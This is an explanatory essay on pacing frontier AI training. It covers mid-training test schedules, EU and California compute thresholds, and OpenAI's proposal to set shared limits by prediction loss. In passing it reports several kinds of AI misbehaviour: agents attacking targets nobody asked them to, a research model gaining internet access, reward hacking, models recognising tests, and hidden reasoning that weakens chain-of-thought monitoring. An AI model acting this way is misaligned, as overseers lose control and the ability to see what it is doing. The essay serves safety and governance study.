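OpenAI also moved away from scheduling tests around large pretraining runs. AiNews reported that, with the 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company was expanding automated tests and keeping expert-led studies because models were being updated more often and depended less on major new runs. Under the framework, a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. To apply the rule for Critical models, OpenAI has to know during training what a model can do.

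That rule became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. There had also been a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

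In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

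A Chinese news report, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the procedure:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
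4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them. They fit reinforcement learning better than a compute interval does. Reward hacking became dominant in some of the Llama runs within 15 steps, which used far less compute than it takes to double the training total, so a company that waited for a doubling would have missed the change. But a safety case written before a run can't show what the model will learn during it, so the protection depends on the monitoring.

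OpenAI uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

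A second pause soon followed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Continuous monitoring allows a faster response to visible signs of trouble, but it doesn't replace capability tests, because a model can gain a dangerous skill without using it.

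### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. A developer planning a run that large may therefore have to give notice before training begins.

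By the usual rule for estimating compute, Llama 3.1 405B passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. A model's abilities don't necessarily change in any special way at that point. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite its compute, and the Commission can extend the duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

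California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and covers developers that have used that much compute or intend to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, send the state a summary of the risks from models used internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

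If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes about 20 months to cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that they double effective compute every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with only 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. More and more models of a given ability will therefore fall below a fixed threshold, even as growing compute budgets bring more models above it.

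Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards both thresholds. California's law names reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. The EU's total includes all activities meant to improve a model before release. It also includes private training samples that are discarded, so it probably includes the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning.

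Counting the compute used to generate tokens in reinforcement learning can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 13 trillion tokens, which takes 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then generates 3 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and trains on those too. Training on the generated tokens adds 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Generating them adds another 0.6 × 10²⁴ and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it.

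Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A short reinforcement learning run could make an open model much better at a dangerous task while using far less compute than that.

Neither law specifies how often to test during training. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at trigger points along the way. They choose and justify the trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, the compute a model uses to answer, who has access to it or what tools it has. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some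 exceptions. A company could satisfy the Code by testing at every fourfold increase in compute, every month or after each post-training run, so the Code's value depends on how closely the Commission examines the company's justification.

OpenAI addresses legal requirements and its own policies in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that meet the legal definitions. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

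### How often to test

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) simulated how testing can fail to give early warning. Testers either underestimated how dangerous the models were or noticed too late that a model had crossed a threshold. Competition between companies and uncertainty about how abilities develop made these failures worse. The simulation is theoretical, so it helps explain why delays matter but can't be used to estimate how long they are at a real company.

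A simpler calculation shows how more frequent tests can help. Suppose a run lasts 160 days at constant speed and ends with 16 times the compute of the last fully tested model. After the new model matches the old one's compute, it is equally likely to cross a dangerous level of ability in each of the four doublings that follow. Each test before the end uses a copy of the model that has gone through a short learning-rate decay, so that the test doesn't understate the model's ability. The decay takes 5% as much compute as the run has used so far.

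| Schedule | Tests | Longest gap | Average delay | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase | 2 | 120 days | 46 days | 1% |
| Every doubling | 4 | 80 days | 21 days | 4% |
| Every 20 days | 8 | 20 days | 9 days | 18% |

Testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase more than halves the average delay and takes about 3% more compute. Testing every 20 days shortens the average delay by another 12 days but takes a further 13% more compute, most of which could be avoided by averaging recent weights instead of running a decay.

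Another advantage of the 20-day schedule is that its tests get closer together in relative terms as the run goes on. The last test before the end comes at 14 times the old model's compute, leaving only a 1.14-fold increase. Early tests matter less, because a run that hasn't caught up with a model already judged safe is unlikely to have passed it in a dangerous skill, unless the training data has changed. So it makes sense to test rarely at first and more often as a run approaches and passes the most capable model already tested. Two company policies contain versions of this idea. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model had come out just below a threshold. Google may test more often if progress is fast enough to use up its buffer.

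Frequent tests help less if the results are slow to arrive. If each test in the table takes 30 days and training continues meanwhile, the average delays become 76, 51 and 39 days, so quadrupling the number of tests only roughly halves the delay. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes that companies publish how long they take to build a model alongside how long they take to check it. When checking takes longer than building, as in Anthropic's biology studies, no schedule of full tests can keep up.

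Most current policies combine quick, frequent tests with thorough, occasional ones, which is probably the best use of limited staff. Automated tests can run on every important checkpoint without stopping the training run, and a rising score can trigger a full assessment. The work then mostly takes people's time, since a full assessment involves fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and asking experts to interpret the results. OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

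This arrangement works only while quick tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. In programming and cybersecurity, developers can keep writing harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. In biology, Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests, so running them more often would add little. Anthropic responded by applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed. This has a downside if the model turns out to be harmless, but it doesn't depend on catching the right moment in training.

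## OpenAI's proposal to set shared limits by prediction loss

Company policies and laws mostly time their checks by compute, dates or stages of development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers also use loss. They would agree on common limits, and none would train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has a clear advantage over compute here, because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method. But it reflects almost none of what reinforcement learning adds, and different developers' loss figures aren't yet comparable.

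### Prediction as the source of ability

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, which can seem aimed at separate skills, harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He describes this as training a compressor, because a good predictor can store text in less space. A token that the model gave probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a million tokens take 1.43 million bits with a model whose loss is 0.99 nats per token, and 1.10 million bits with one whose loss is 0.76.

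If he is right, loss on unseen text measures the ability that later training can draw out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, such as its tools) lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

OpenAI hesitated before publishing its figures because they show competitors where the company stands. Pachocki writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

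### The published figures

The main figures appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column below shows each loss as the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | The start of groundbreaking results in mathematics |
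| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki also thinks that another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

The step from 0.76 to 0.68 is as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the same gain in ability. It is also hard to know how much of the excess loss (the loss above the lowest possible on this text) the step would remove. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, the step would halve the excess, but if it is 0.40, the step would remove only 22% of it.

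The losses are measured in nats per token on held-out code, as Raschka explains. Code is often easier to predict than prose because names recur and brackets have to close, which is one reason these losses are so much lower than most in the literature. They aren't comparable with losses from other papers because the text and the tokenizer differ.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and was far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2.

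Some of that shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.94 nats per token instead of 0.91, so a newer model could improve by 0.03 nats and appear not to have improved.

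The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. He also objects to the use of code. Recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability to predict text improves. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. A small test set adds little noise when every model is tested on the same passages. The larger risk is that the test set doesn't represent code in general, let alone other text.

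### How a limit would work

The proposal followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to which Pachocki links. Amodei argued that companies must improve models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack.

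Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

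A limit on the rate of progress needs a unit, and OpenAI proposes prediction loss. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people setting the pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling laws, gave the fullest reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In his summary of the proposal, developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each commits not to cross a limit until it has reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

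Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a developer's best base model is at 0.76. The developer could keep improving its base models until they reached 0.70. Before going lower, it might have to show that its monitors catch a stated share of sabotage attempts. The next limit would then apply.

A binding version of this proposal would have to specify which text to measure loss on. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, explains that each company measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare only the slopes of the companies' loss curves, not their values. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code might correspond to 0.60 or 0.80 on Anthropic's.

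Measuring loss per byte on a shared text would remove much of this problem, but developers would have to keep the text out of their training data. Training on the text lowers a model's loss on it without a matching gain in ability. Under a limit, a developer has no reason to do this deliberately, because its model would reach the limit sooner. Accidental contamination would still be unfair to the developers it affected. Fresh text avoids contamination but changes the scale, so evaluators would have to test older models on it too.

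If developers test their own models, competitors have to trust the results they report. Amodei's embedded evaluators could instead run the test inside each company, so the weights would not have to leave. They would need new text each time, because running the test could reveal the text to the developer.

Deciding where to set the limits may be the hardest part. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to the graph, nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's figures cover only one company's models, and the model at 0.76 had probably gone through a lot of further training before it produced new mathematics. Another developer's model might reach the same ability at a different loss, as happens with small models trained on different text.

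Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that aren't comparable, because how loss changes within one family of models is already informative. He calls on every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

### Better methods count, but reinforcement learning doesn't

Tenobrus, a METR researcher speaking personally, wasn't sure loss is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit doesn't account for these gains, but a loss limit does if they come in pretraining.

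Reinforcement learning improves a model and adds to its compute total, but it doesn't lower the base model's loss. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower that loss either.

Anthropic's reply shows how large the difference can be. The next table uses oaoage's figures for OpenAI's models. AECI is a capability index on which higher scores are better.

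| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. If OpenAI had adopted a loss limit of 0.90 after GPT-4, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

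How much would a limit slow progress, then? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, combines many benchmarks into one scale. He then fitted

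index score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as total progress (interval 35% to 75%). If that rate held under a limit, models would take about two years to gain what they would otherwise have gained in one.

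Ivanov treats a halving as the most a limit could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. There are good reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Developers who couldn't lower their loss would put more money and people into reinforcement learning, which might then improve faster than before. OpenAI's record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also suggests that a company can make a lot of progress for years with hardly any change in loss. But if some of the open models improved by learning from the answers of stronger closed ones, a limit on everyone would remove part of that improvement.

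His data also makes Ord's objection to using code less worrying, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's curve would look the same on other text. He measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the tokenizer. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them didn't change the main result. His work also shows that researchers can compare models from different developers on one scale when the base weights are public.

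Kaplan's most serious objection, as oaoage reports it, is that a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Models learn reward hacking during reinforcement learning, so making it the main route to progress could increase some of the risks the limit was meant to reduce.

### Ways to move the number

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by how they set up training or format the test. The simplest way is to make a model worse at predicting without making it less useful. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

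A less obvious version would be to multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary. The model's most likely next token would stay the same, but its loss would rise by about 0.1 nats, for example from 0.70 to about 0.80. That is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator could catch this by checking the model's confidence, since it would never give a token a probability above about 90%, even when the next token was obvious.

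Other methods would look more like normal development. A developer could report the loss before the final learning-rate decay lowers it, and treat the decay as part of post-training. It could also train on less of the kind of text used in the test. If the test is code, a model trained on less code would stay above the limit for longer while still improving at biology or persuasion.

Evaluators could reduce these problems by testing a copy of the model after a learning-rate decay and by using several kinds of text. The agreement would also have to define where pretraining ends. Many developers now finish by training on worked reasoning and instructions. This stage greatly improved exam scores in the ZGCM-1 run. If the definition excluded it, a developer could move much of its pretraining there.

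### Other measures for pacing

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects loss as a basis for limits. Apart from the effects of tokenizers and test data, he argues that the ability to predict text doesn't correspond closely to autonomy or the misuse of tools. He would set limits by testing which tasks agents complete in isolated environments and whether they stay within their permissions.

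Such tests measure the danger more directly, but a model may recognize that it is being tested, and developers have to keep replacing tests that models have mastered. Loss has no pass mark, so a model can't master it in the same way. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who welcomed OpenAI's figures, called loss a natural measure for many pacing schemes to track and set limits on.

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. In a reply four days later, Kaplan praised loss as a research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but proposed combining several measures. According to oaoage, these cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

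This combination would cover reinforcement learning and the kind of progress that worries Amodei most. But research speed-up is much harder to measure than loss, as the wide range of METR's estimate for Anthropic shows.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies use for research to make models more capable, rather than limiting the results of that research. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research. Under a cap, much of that compute would go to serving customers and to safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, by about a year.

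Their compute cap treats pretraining and reinforcement learning alike, so developers would gain nothing by moving compute from one to the other. But it wouldn't account for a method that got more from the same compute. A loss limit would account for such a method in pretraining, so the two limits could be used together.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Loss may also track how much a model can work out internally, which matters for safety in its own right. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating or other bad intentions. If a model can do more of its reasoning internally, developers have less to read.

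Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and concludes that lowering a base model's loss consistently increases this ability. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, gives an estimate that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without any visible reasoning. On the current trend, that figure would reach an hour in 2027.

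A correlation like this could partly reflect newer models being better at most things. Still, the link is plausible, because a base model has to predict each token without first writing out its reasoning, so training it to predict better rewards it for doing more of that reasoning internally. A loss limit would therefore be useful even if reinforcement learning continues to make models more capable, because it would slow at least one source of the growth in reasoning that developers can't read.

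It wouldn't stop that growth, which also depends on the network's design. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each token. By Barlark's summary, Astra's performance without visible reasoning was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 standard deviations above the trend on another. Those figures depend on which models are used to fit the trend. OpenAI included Astra in its own fit, which makes Astra look normal.

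A developer could therefore stay above a loss limit and still build a model that is much harder to monitor. Evaluators would have to measure unwritten reasoning directly to catch this. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how long a task their models can complete without a chain of thought, and the loss of their base models, as OpenAI has done.
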